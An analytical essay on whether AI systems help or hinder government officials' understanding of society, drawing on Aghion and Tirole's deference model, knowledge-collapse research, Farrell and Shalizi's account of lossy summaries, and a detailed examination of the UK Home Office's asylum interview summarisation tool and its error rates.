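Even an official who could check a system may decide not to. The economists Aghion and Tirole explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), though they were writing about human subordinates. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, but if she doesn't know the facts, she does better to accept his proposal than to choose blindly. So she "rubber-stamps" it, and he has the real authority. They observe that a country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

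An AI system can take the subordinate's place in their model. Suppose an official has to decide, town by town, what kind of flood defence to build. A right decision is worth B to her. She can investigate a case herself and chooses how thoroughly to do it, which sets the probability E that she learns the facts. This costs her BE²/2, so each further step towards certainty costs more than the one before. The system knows the facts with probability e. When it does, it makes a proposal that suits her with probability κ, meaning that she would have chosen the same thing had she known what it knows. An unsuitable decision is worth nothing to her, and so is no decision. Her expected gain is

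EB + (1 − E)κeB − BE²/2

A little more investigation brings her the right decision more often, but in a share κe of cases she would have got it anyway by accepting the proposal. The extra benefit of raising E is therefore B(1 − κe), the extra cost is BE, and her best choice is the point where they are equal:

E = 1 − κe

Let κ be 0.9. If the system has the facts in half of all cases (e = 0.5), she learns them herself in 55 per cent (E = 0.55). If e rises to 0.99, E falls to about 0.11. The system's proposal decides a case when the system has the facts and she does not. The share of such cases, (1 − E)e, rises from about 23 per cent to 88 per cent. She keeps the same legal powers, including the power to overrule any proposal.

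She is also right to investigate less. Her net gain rises from 0.60B to 0.90B, but it would reach only 0.80B if she kept investigating as hard as before, because most of her effort would go into confirming what the system had already told her.

Suppose she believes κ is 0.9 but it is really 0.5, perhaps because the system gives house prices more weight than she would. She still investigates as if it were 0.9, so her net gain is 0.54B instead of the 0.90B she expects. If κ is below about 0.45, she does worse than she would with no system, because without one she would investigate every town fully and gain 0.5B.

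Her occasional checks can expose a system that is generally worse than she believes. In 1,000 cases, she learns the facts in about 109 of them, and the system has nearly always made a proposal in those cases too. She would disagree with around 11 of these proposals if κ were 0.9, but with around 54 if it is 0.5, and anyone who keeps count will notice the difference. Her checks are much less likely to expose a failure confined to a few cases. If the system goes wrong for ten caravan sites among the thousand places, she will look into about one of them, and one disagreement on top of the 11 or so she expects will not alarm her.

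The result depends partly on the assumption that the official investigates at the same time as the system, rather than waiting for its answer. Aghion and Tirole also consider a boss who starts only once a proposal has arrived. Her effort then depends on κ alone, and with κ at 0.9 she learns the facts about one proposal in ten, however good the system is. The share of cases decided by the system's proposals still rises from 45 to 89 per cent as the system improves, but only because more proposals reach her.

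The official in this example also calculates perfectly and has a clear idea of κ. Experiments are needed to find out whether real officials defer more or less than she does.

### What happens to the people who knew

The formula treats the cost of investigating as fixed, but it may rise as officials lose practice. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, describes how that could happen. It divides what people need for a decision into general knowledge and knowledge of their own circumstances. An investor, for example, has to know what a bond is and how much risk she can bear. Each kind of knowledge is more useful to someone who has the other, and people often acquire both through the same effort.

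A caseworker who spends a morning on a disabled man's claim learns whether he qualifies, and also something about how his illness progresses and what doctors leave out of their reports. Some of this reaches her colleagues through conversation and written guidance. They get most of the benefit, so she has little reason to consider it when she decides how hard to work on the file.

An AI system that gives good advice about individual claims removes her main reason for making the effort to learn. She reasonably puts in less effort, and her decisions may improve. But she also contributes less to shared general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world changes. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, gives the example of new diseases. When there is less general knowledge, people gain less from learning, so they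 learn even less.

In the model, this can have a tipping point. Above a certain stock of general knowledge, people keep learning enough to maintain it, and below that level it runs down to nothing. More accurate AI makes this collapse more likely. If people's effort responds strongly enough to good advice and the advice is accurate enough, the high-knowledge outcome disappears. People then receive excellent recommendations about their own circumstances but lack the general understanding to use them. Welfare can therefore rise at first as AI becomes more accurate, and later fall.

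Losing knowledge would make it harder for the flood official to investigate. If the difficulty doubled, from BE²/2 to BE², she would learn the facts in about 5 per cent of cases instead of 11, and the system's proposals would decide 94 per cent. She would be even less likely to discover that κ was lower than she thought.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a reply to the paper, accepts part of the evidence, including a 25 per cent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. It objects, among other things, that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly dealt with this in an extension where AI generates new data by itself. In that extension, the same forces operate unless the data is a perfect substitute for human learning, although some general knowledge survives the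 collapse. A more damaging objection is that the collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to good advice, which nobody has measured.

The proposed remedy is also hard to imagine in practice. It is a temporary moratorium on AI agents until general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the accuracy of their advice. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls it politically infeasible and favors strengthening the ways people pool knowledge they have verified. In the original model, better pooling of human knowledge always raises welfare, which supports this alternative.

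Governments may be less exposed than the public. The MIT Stone Center notes that in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes collective knowledge but does not eliminate it, and a ministry can require its staff to decide some cases unaided. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort is identical to the last, with no elders to pass on what they know. A civil service has such people, and they could slow or stop the decline. But they need juniors who have cases to learn on. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Ide (2025), in which firms that automate entry-level tasks damage this passing on of knowledge.

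### The amateur and the experts

The main objection to the displacement view is that rulers never saw society directly. The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy*, early in the twentieth century, that the political master is always a "dilettante facing the expert" when dealing with trained officials. He thought this held for kings, presidents, parliaments and even a people voting in referendums. Frederick the Great issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Bureaucracies also kept far more secret than their work required and preferred a parliament that knew too little to interfere.

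This refutes any version of the view in which ministers used to understand their countries and AI will take that understanding away. Weber also warned against assuming that whoever is indispensable has power. Slave economies depended on slaves, who had no power. Likewise, a government that cannot run without an AI system has not necessarily handed control to it.

But Weber described how amateur rulers coped by relying on other people who knew things. They assembled boards of experts and used them to check one another. A constitutional king could often steer his administration better than an absolute monarch, because public criticism helped him control the experts, whereas the absolute monarch got his information only from the bureaucracy. Businessmen knew their own trades better than any ministry did, because a miscalculation could ruin them, while officials suffered nothing for a mistake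 in their statistics. Replacing a ministry with an AI system changes how well each of these methods works.

A minister can question an AI system at any hour and as often as she likes. An official has less patience, but his answers are easier to check. He can name the people he spoke to, she can telephone them, and he may lose his post if he lied. His account of his own reasons may be self-serving, but he has to answer for it later, whereas a system faces no penalty if its explanation turns out to be wrong.

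Officials also disagree, and some of them leak. A civil servant who loses an argument inside the ministry can take it to a rival department, a legislator or a journalist, and the minister may read in the newspaper what her own staff kept from her. An AI system that never defies orders would not do this. But much of the secrecy that Weber complained of came from officials protecting their position. A system under proper control would not have this motive, so it might show the minister files that her staff would have withheld, although the department or company that sets it up may have its own interests to protect.

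Adding staff helps only if people make different mistakes. Suppose three officials read the same 1,000 files and each overlooks a serious problem in 100 of them. If their oversights are independent, all three will miss the same problem in about one file. Three copies of an AI model with a fixed blind spot will all miss the same 100 problems. Real officials fall somewhere in between, because they attended the same schools and follow the same manual. If a shared cause accounts for half of each official's oversights, all three will miss at least 50 of the same problems.

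The comparison therefore depends on how varied the ministry was. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds a related problem in a theoretical model of systems that pool people's beliefs. In the model, replacing several specialised local systems with a single global one makes people's learning worse on at least one subject. A government could copy Weber's rulers and set models from different companies against each other, but those models are trained on much of the same public text, so they will probably share some mistakes.

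An AI system is clearly easier to inspect than a human official. A department that has kept a fixed version of a system can give it 10,000 old claims, change one fact in each, such as the claimant's district, and count how many decisions change. No one can do this with an official, who remembers the files and gets tired. Close supervision can also discourage human staff. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out, and if their aims differ enough, he withholds information that would help her investigate. Checking an AI system more often need not reduce its effort.

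Running a system repeatedly can show that it treats two districts differently, but not which district it treats correctly. To find that out, the department needs a set of claims with answers it trusts, and those answers have to come from someone who can still decide a claim by hand.

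## The case that AI changes what is missed and who benefits

Defenders of the restoration and displacement views mostly agree that the AI system itself captures society in detail, but they disagree about how much of that detail reaches the people in charge. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that the system captures society in such detail. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that a language model also simplifies society, but leaves out different things than older simplifications did, and that people will fight over who benefits from these gaps.

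### Why every picture of society leaves something out

Farrell and Shalizi start from Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people have limited ability to gather and process information. People cope with these limits by coarse-graining, or replacing detail with simpler summaries. Macaques do this too. They exchange signals of submission and can then predict who would win a fight without remembering every past encounter. A society of millions needs simplifications on a larger scale, and prices, censuses and official statistics provide them.

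An earlier article the two wrote with a psychologist and a sociologist, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), calls such summaries "lossy", meaning that they are incomplete, selective and impossible to reverse. For example, a national total of 100 jobs doesn't show that 60 are in one region and 40 in the other. The losses can be serious. Before 2008, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

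A language model belongs on the same list. Training adjusts the numbers inside it until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, and it retains mainly the patterns in that text. When the model reads a ministry's files, it simplifies them in its internal layers and again in the summary it writes.

### Wheat at 56 pounds

Farrell and Shalizi take their example of winners and losers from William Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis* (1991), a history of Chicago and the farming region around it. Wheat used to travel in sacks that kept each farmer's crop separate until the final sale. Grain elevators, tall warehouses with steam-powered conveyor belts, could move loose grain far more cheaply, but their operators wanted to mix many farmers' wheat in the same bin. In the 1850s the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, made this possible by sorting wheat into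 grades. A farmer now received a receipt for an equal quantity of the same grade, and a dealer in New York could order "No. 2 spring" by telegraph without seeing a sample.

Grading fixed a real problem, which was that wheat prices barely reflected quality. In 1852 four farmers brought wheat to the city. One load had sprouted, another was dirty, a third had dirt and chaff that the farmer had added on purpose, and the fourth was clean. All four farmers got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel, so they had little reason to clean their wheat.

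The grades then created a new blind spot. Under the rules of 1860, spring wheat that weighed more than 59 pounds a bushel was No. 1, wheat from 56 to 59 pounds was No. 2, and anything lighter was "Rejected". Suppose an elevator operator took in 1,000 bushels of No. 2 at 59 pounds and 1,000 bushels of Rejected at 55. Mixed, they made 2,000 bushels at 57 pounds, all of it No. 2. If the grades differed in price by ten cents a bushel, he gained $100 without improving any of the wheat. He could gain $300 by mixing the same 1,000 bushels of heavy wheat with 3,000 bushels of the light wheat, which would bring the whole lot to exactly 56 pounds a bushel.

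Farmers felt robbed, but Cronon writes that the nature of the theft was "difficult to define". Each farmer had received the correct price for his grade. The operator profited from differences within a grade, which he could measure but the grade did not record.

Someone who knows more than a summary records can profit from a government that relies on it. Suppose a ministry pays a contractor for every unemployed person whom an AI system classes as "ready for work", and only the contractor sees the underlying scores. The contractor can concentrate on people just below the threshold and neglect those far below it. The minister's figures will improve and will be accurate, but they won't show this neglect.

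Farrell and Shalizi stress how hard it was for farmers to mobilise against a system that seemed merely technical. Cronon's history also shows how the system changed. The Board of Trade and the Chicago newspapers, which knew the business from the inside, led the campaign against the elevators. A farmers' meeting in 1870 complained of monopoly but did not discuss grading in detail. An early state law had failed because enforcing it required a civil suit, which nobody in the grain trade would risk bringing. The Illinois constitution of 1870 then forbade elevators to mix grades without permission and required them to publish their stocks every week. State inspectors took over grading the next year, and by 1874 eastern ports accepted Chicago's grades without dispute. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate.

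People without much technical knowledge got redress because insiders could explain the trick and had their own reasons to expose it. That is encouraging for critics of AI in government only if someone can explain the harm from AI as simply. The sum with 59 and 55 pounds is short and easy to follow, but nobody can yet write out the equivalent for a neural network.

### From the redlined map to the credit score

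Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade had already written about this difficulty in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*. They treat machine learning as the successor to the paper bureaucracy Scott described, because both sort people into categories and act on the result. They worry that machine learning's categories are harder for people to see. A person who knows how an office has classified her can dispute the decision, organise with others in the same position or change her behaviour, and officials sometimes revise the category in response.

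Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race or marital status, or wrote off whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black. This "redlining" was visible on a map. After the law forbade such discrimination, lenders turned to scores for individuals, and later to machine learning on much weaker signals. Farrell and Fourcade accept that such scores avoid open discrimination, but they think racial disparities persist in a form that is harder to see. If a bank refuses two applicants because of different combinations of signals, they may never learn that they share a grievance.

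The economist William Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, finds the account powerful but incomplete. He notes that it seems to describe the capitalist West and would need changes for China or Russia. He also points out two weaknesses of machine learning. As a data set grows, chance correlations multiply and real causes become harder to pick out. Patterns also have no meaning apart from the context that produced them, and that context is harder to recover than the patterns. For example, a fall in complaints to a housing office could mean that repairs have improved or that tenants have given up.

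Janeway is more hopeful about politics. Regulators had caught up with Uber and Airbnb, and American officials had rediscovered antitrust law. He wonders whether these are signs of what the economic anthropologist Karl Polanyi called a "double movement", in which the spread of markets provokes society to protect itself. He writes that it would "at least be pretty to think so", but doesn't claim to know.

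### Good on average

Farrell and Shalizi's main technical argument is that developers train models to perform well on average, which means accepting worse results in rare situations to get better results in common ones.

Suppose 990 of every 1,000 benefit claims are ordinary and ten are unusual. One model decides 99 per cent of the ordinary claims correctly and gets every unusual one wrong. Another decides 97 per cent of the ordinary claims and nine of the ten unusual ones correctly. The first is correct in about 98 per cent of all cases and the second in about 97, so training for average accuracy favours the model that fails every unusual claimant. A minister who sees only the average will favour it too. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how models lose rare knowledge and warns that current evaluation practices obscure such failures.

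A model may also give no sign that a case is unlike those it learned from. Farrell and Shalizi cite Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein's observation that a human official can use a strange case to refine her understanding of a policy, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence. The political scientist Daniel Berliner similarly objects to automated reading of public comments, because comments are often most valuable when they contain something new.

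### The "cockeyed synopticon"

Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless accept much of the restoration view. Large organizations hold information they don't know they have. Papers in a Nebraska field office might become valuable if combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. Once the papers are machine-readable, language models can do much of the combining, which eases Hayek's problem.

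They call the result a "cockeyed synopticon", combining "synoptic", which means seeing things together, with "panopticon", a prison designed so that a guard could watch every inmate. Officials would get a wide view assembled from many pieces, as in an insect's compound eye. The view would be cockeyed because each piece is a simplification and combining them loses more detail. Their worst case is closer to Terry Gilliam's film *Brazil*, in which an insect jammed in a teleprinter sets off a chain of errors, than to the all-seeing state of *1984*.

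The branches of the American armed services use different terms, and the confusion is serious enough that the Pentagon has a programme to agree on definitions. Language models are very good at translating between these vocabularies. But some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the branches operate, and a smooth translation could hide these until a joint operation goes wrong. Farrell and Shalizi think the benefits of such translation probably far outweigh the risks.

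They are more critical of Dean Ball's hope that AI agents will carry out a leader's orders without loss, because officials do more than pass orders down. In the first half of the twentieth century, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the American economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and no calculation could settle how much of one goal to give up for the other. Officials at every level face such choices and keep adjusting to one another.

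Farrell adds in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a commentary on the paper, that reformers disagree about whom a government should respond to. DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the federal administration, treated officials as answerable mainly to the people at the top. Other reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. Reformers who share DOGE's view will judge AI by whether leaders' orders reach officials, while the others will judge it by whether complaints from the public, such as a tenant's, reach them.

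Farrell and Shalizi make what they call a hesitant bet that a bureaucracy using language models will be "less amenable to control than critics fear and proponents hope". Because nobody can tell exactly what a model filters out, leaders will struggle to bias it precisely, and officials will struggle to make up for what is missing. Citizens may know that something is hurting them without being able to name it. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect more conflict, and stranger kinds of it.

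### What better models would change

Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that AI is about to match human judgement in every area, an idea they trace to the science fiction of the 1990s. One of them asked a person close to DOGE whether firing experts would endanger national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and make most of the posts unnecessary anyway. But some of Farrell and Shalizi's claims would hold even if such systems arrived.

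Any summary will still leave something out, but not necessarily anything the minister needs, so this claim alone cannot decide between the three views. People will also still gain or lose by where a line is drawn whenever money depends on it, as with the wheat. A more capable model would not settle choices between values, a limit that Caputo also accepts. Human officials cannot calculate the answers either, so this is only a weak reason to prefer a human adviser.

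Their claim about rare cases, which they apply to any plausible AGI descended from current technology, depends more on how good models are. A trade-off between common and rare cases does not determine how well a model handles either. A later model might correctly decide 99.5 per cent of the ordinary claims and six of the ten unusual ones, beating both earlier models on average. It would still do worse on unusual claims than on ordinary ones, but it might do better on them than a tired official.

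AI can be tested in medicine because doctors can often establish the right answer. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each diagnosed 36 of 40 diseases correctly, while DeepSeek-V3.2 diagnosed 27. DeepRare, a system that consults guidelines and genetic databases, reached 70.6 per cent accuracy across 3,604 patients, according to the review *AI agents in clinical practice*. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that ten specialists who examined 180 of DeepRare's cases rated the accuracy of its citations at 95.4 per cent.

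Access to earlier cases seems to matter a great deal. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) attributes its system's gains on rare diseases to retrieving confirmed cases. Further training on examples, by contrast, often made models worse with unfamiliar groups of patients. Specialised software may still be the better choice. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) found language models less accurate than older programs built to help doctors identify rare diseases.

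These results weaken the claim about cases that are rare but known. Somebody has already described each of these diseases, so a system can look up the description. When someone first complains about a new kind of fraud, the system has no earlier case to retrieve, and Farrell and Shalizi's argument is largely untested for new cases like this.

Models also have trouble with minority opinions, even though these are neither new nor especially rare. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten questions, tested 18 models as summarisers, and found that the models systematically under-represented minority views. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the scores came from a smaller model that the researchers had trained on people's ratings, and its correlation with human judgements was only about 0.48, where 1 is perfect.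 The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, but *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (September 2026) still treats representing minorities faithfully as a research problem.

Models may also get better at showing users when an answer is uncertain. Farrell and Shalizi point to conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns the whole range of answers consistent with past data, so a wide range means the answer is uncertain. But the method's guarantees assume that new cases resemble old ones, so this warning is least reliable when something new has happened.

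Models could become more opaque as they improve. *Think Fast* (2026) finds that leading models can, without writing out any reasoning, do tasks that take people minutes, and that the length of such tasks has doubled roughly every year since 2019. The more a model can do this way, the less an official can learn from the reasoning it does write out. Researchers may learn to read models' internal workings, and Farrell and Shalizi leave open whether a different design would be easier to understand.

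The hesitant bet rests on this opacity, which is a better reason to doubt that rulers can correct a model's summaries than to doubt that they can control them. A leader does not have to understand a model to keep a subject out of its reports. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that developers have trained Chinese models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that the training is patchy but likely to improve. Opacity does little to prevent such crude suppression, though it is a much greater obstacle to an honest minister who wants to know what her summary has left out. Some rulers might therefore gain control over what their officials read and still see society no better. Others would not gain even that control if subordinates learned to slant the documents fed to the model, or if, as Eddie Yang argues of authoritarian states, repression had removed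 the evidence of dissent that the model needed.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Do the summaries keep what matters? The restoration view needs them to. On the mixed view, the losses will fall mainly on unusual cases and on people with little influence.

2. Can officials check the summaries? Someone who holds the displacement view can accept that most summaries are good and still object that a minister cannot find the bad ones.

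3. Can people check systems more capable than themselves? If they can, a minister could use findings that she could never have produced. If they cannot, better AI will leave her more dependent on it.

4. Does the picture survive the reactions of the people in it? Taxpayers, claimants and junior officials may change what they do or write once they know that a model is reading it.

5. Who controls the system? A president, a supplier and a parliament would each want to see different things, and whoever sets the system up can decide what the others see.

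## Whether AI summaries keep what officials need to know

A summary can fail an official by stating something false, giving true facts a misleading emphasis, or leaving out something she needed.

In an asylum interview, a man might say that police in his country held him for two nights, then came back a month later and threatened his brother. He might not remember the exact date of his arrest. A summary would be false if it gave the length of his detention as two weeks. Another might open with his failure to remember the date and mention the detention only in its last line, which would probably make a reader doubt him even though every word was true. A third might leave out the threat to his brother, which could be the best evidence that the police are still interested in the family.

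Researchers often score summaries on precision and recall, two measures from the study of search engines. Precision is the share of the summary's statements that the source supports, and recall is the share of the source's important facts that the summary includes. If an interview contains ten important facts, and a summary correctly states seven of them and nothing else, the summary's precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 70 per cent.

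An official can check the summary's precision by looking up its seven statements in the transcript. She can check its recall only by reading the whole transcript and deciding which facts are important, the work the summary was supposed to save her. Neither measure detects a change of emphasis, because the same seven facts in a different order get the same scores.

Officials may also notice a false statement because it contradicts a passport stamp or a medical report. An omission is harder to notice, because a summary that leaves out the threat to the brother reads exactly like a good summary of an interview in which no such threat was mentioned. A form with fixed headings can help, though only with subjects its designer thought of. If one heading is "threats to relatives", the system must either report the threat or write "none", and an official can look for evidence against "none".

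A second AI system could check a summary for gaps, although models have been surprisingly bad at noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave models a text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, scored 69.6 per cent on a measure that combines precision and recall. Ordinary file-comparison software does the same task perfectly. Newer models may do better, but checking a summary is harder in another respect, because a summary leaves out nearly everything and the checker must judge which omissions matter.

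### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise interviews like the imagined one. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns a transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document for a caseworker, a junior official who decides on the state's behalf whether the claimant may stay. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries.

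The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of the summaries in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. The department chose two available offices rather than a representative sample. Staff logged their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without it.

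People who had summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to about 49. Quality reviewers then looked at a sample of the decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. They attributed none of the faults they found to the tool.

This is reassuring only about summaries that somebody has already checked. Technical specialists reviewed every summary before decision-makers saw it and removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so the trial could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad one. The Home Office also acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test fully for different effects on different groups. Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation that opposes the tools, points out in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that outsiders do not know how the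 9 per cent were spread across nationalities, languages or difficult cases. If most involved speakers of one language, those speakers faced a far higher risk of a bad summary than the average suggests.

Many accounts of the tool also cite the pilot's finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The figure seems to come from a survey with 26 replies, which would make it six people. About 20 of the 26 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information.

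Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, a news article on the pilot, misreported this last result as less than half of the caseworkers thinking the tool gave them the "correct information". The journalist changed the document's meaning while summarising it, as people often do. Anyone can catch the mistake because the Home Office published the original.

### Reading everything, 23 minutes faster

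The tool came into operational use on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide a claim (Norris, 2026). He added that the department's regular quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support.

If caseworkers follow the rule and read the transcript, an omission in the summary should do little harm, because they will find the missing fact there. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a critical article in an online newsletter, doubts that they can do this and still save the 23 minutes. The pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so the article argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

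That claim goes too far, because pilot users described the summary as a refresher, and someone who already knows what a case is about can read the transcript faster without skipping any of it. But skimming would also save time, and nobody can tell from the staff's own logs whether people skimmed or read everything faster. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages people open, or by removing a known fact from some summaries, giving them to experienced caseworkers, and checking whether their decisions still take account of that fact.

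Even a caseworker who reads every page may read differently once she has a summary in mind. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament, Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue that a human signature on the decision does not solve this problem, because the tools shape what the human sees first. They also say that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with the minister's rule, since a caseworker can read both documents without comparing them. The 11 pilot users interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

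Caseworkers also have reasons to hurry. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, a British information service on immigration law, the official borders inspectorate found that managers often put productivity ahead of reviewing and learning from past work. It also found that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2 per cent, typically after about 11 months in the job. These findings predate the full rollout, so they are not evidence of how caseworkers use the summaries. But a new caseworker with a target to meet is less likely than an experienced one to notice that something is missing from a summary.

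### What counted as a failure

Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, after the rollout, and failed 45 of them. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on freedom-of-information replies, written parliamentary answers and letters from ministers, made the results public in October. The group compared the 22 per cent failure rate with the pilot's 9 per cent and concluded that the error rate was higher in live use.

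Whether that comparison is fair depends on what the experts were looking for. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* quotes the department's definition of a failed summary, which is one that the expert did not find useful for getting oriented in the case or scored 2 or below for consistency. Relevance, another of the form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a bad relevance score cannot make a summary fail.

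A summary that never mentioned the threat to the man's brother could therefore pass. An expert might still fail a summary as useless for orientation if the omission was bad enough, but the pass rate does not show how often summaries left out important facts.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Technical specialists | Subject-matter experts |
| Which summaries | All of them, before use | 203, about 0.3 per cent of the total |
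| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low consistency score |
| Share that failed | 9 per cent | 22 per cent at the first review |

The 9 and 22 per cent figures come from tests with different standards, so the difference does not show that the tool got worse. The later test had a more lenient standard for omissions, which makes its higher figure more worrying. But its experts could also reject an accurate and complete summary as unhelpful, and the pilot's specialists might have accepted the same summary.

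The 22 per cent failure rate is uncertain. The newsletter article reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed, which leaves 19 unexplained once the failures are counted. Excluding those 19 would raise the rate to about 24 per cent. The experts also gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 failed. If all 30 had also failed the first review, the second may have confirmed only two thirds of the original failures, or 15 per cent of the sample. If all 30 had passed the first review, the total would be 75 failures, or 37 per cent. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* notes that the group found the procedure for failing a summary unclear.

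It is also unclear how the experts picked the 203. Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", which usually means inspecting a small number of files that may not have been chosen at random. The 22 per cent figure would overstate the problem across the estimated 70,000 cases in those months if the experts concentrated on difficult interviews, and understate it if they chose short and simple ones. The figures support the narrower conclusion that, by the department's own standard, at least one in seven of the summaries it checked was unfit for use.

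Caseworkers can report bad summaries to a feedback inbox, which received only seven reports in four months, according to the newsletter article. If just 1% of the 70,000 cases had bad summaries, there would have been 700 of them. Some caseworkers may have noticed faults without reporting them, but the low number could also mean that caseworkers read the summaries too quickly to notice faults.

The policy search tool has a different weakness. It relies on the department's country notes, which are already summaries of other reports, as Open Rights Group points out, so even a faithful answer will omit whatever the notes leave out. In its pilot, the tool saved users an average of 37 minutes per case, and 79 per cent of survey respondents were confident that it represented the notes accurately.

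### What the claimant could have corrected

The claimant knows best what he said in the interview, but he does not see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August 2026 that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" that AI has played a part in their case. Alsherif and Deen add that claimants cannot correct the summaries. A claimant can still dispute a refusal, but if the letter does not mention his brother, he cannot tell whether the caseworker rejected that evidence or never noticed it.

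The public has the pilot evaluation, the ministers' answers and what campaigners have obtained. The Home Office has refused to release the instructions it gives the model, and Open Rights Group says the department has disclosed its data-protection assessments only with parts blacked out. The instructions may state which subjects a summary has to cover, in which case an outsider who read them could tell whether an omission came from the design or from the model.

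Three barristers commissioned by the group concluded in March 2026 that the department was probably acting unlawfully. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that their concerns included procedural fairness, data protection and equality law. No court has endorsed their opinion in the published record of the dispute. The group also points out that average monthly asylum decisions after April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29 per cent longer. The figures are evidence against the ministers' claims of greater efficiency, but they are weak evidence about the tool because staffing, policy and the mix of claims also changed the workload.

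The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make every decision and that the tools only help them find their way through interviews and policy. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports this reply and a promise to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it decides what to inspect next year. An inspector with access to the transcripts could find out whether the summaries keep the important facts by listing those facts for a random set of interviews before reading the summaries.

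### True facts, different decisions

The asylum checks did not measure emphasis separately, but Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured one form of it in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They compared 4,900 science summaries by ten language models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a summary might change "the patients in this trial improved" to "the treatment helps patients", which drops the limits of the trial and turns a past result into a general claim.

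Most of the models made broader claims in their summaries than the original texts did, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. If 10 per cent of the human summaries contained one, about 35 per cent of the models' summaries would.

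Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, which is a reason not to assume that the next model will fix the problem. However, all ten models tested are now old, and their successors may behave differently. The results are still relevant to governments, which often keep using a model long after its developer has released better ones. Open Rights Group reports that both Home Office tools run on GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and was among the models that overgeneralised most.

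After a pilot scheme reduces reoffending among 80 volunteers in one prison, a minister might receive a summary that says only "The scheme reduces reoffending." This is the sort of sentence she would want in a briefing, but it gives her no reason to ask who took part, and she might extend the scheme to prisoners who never volunteered.

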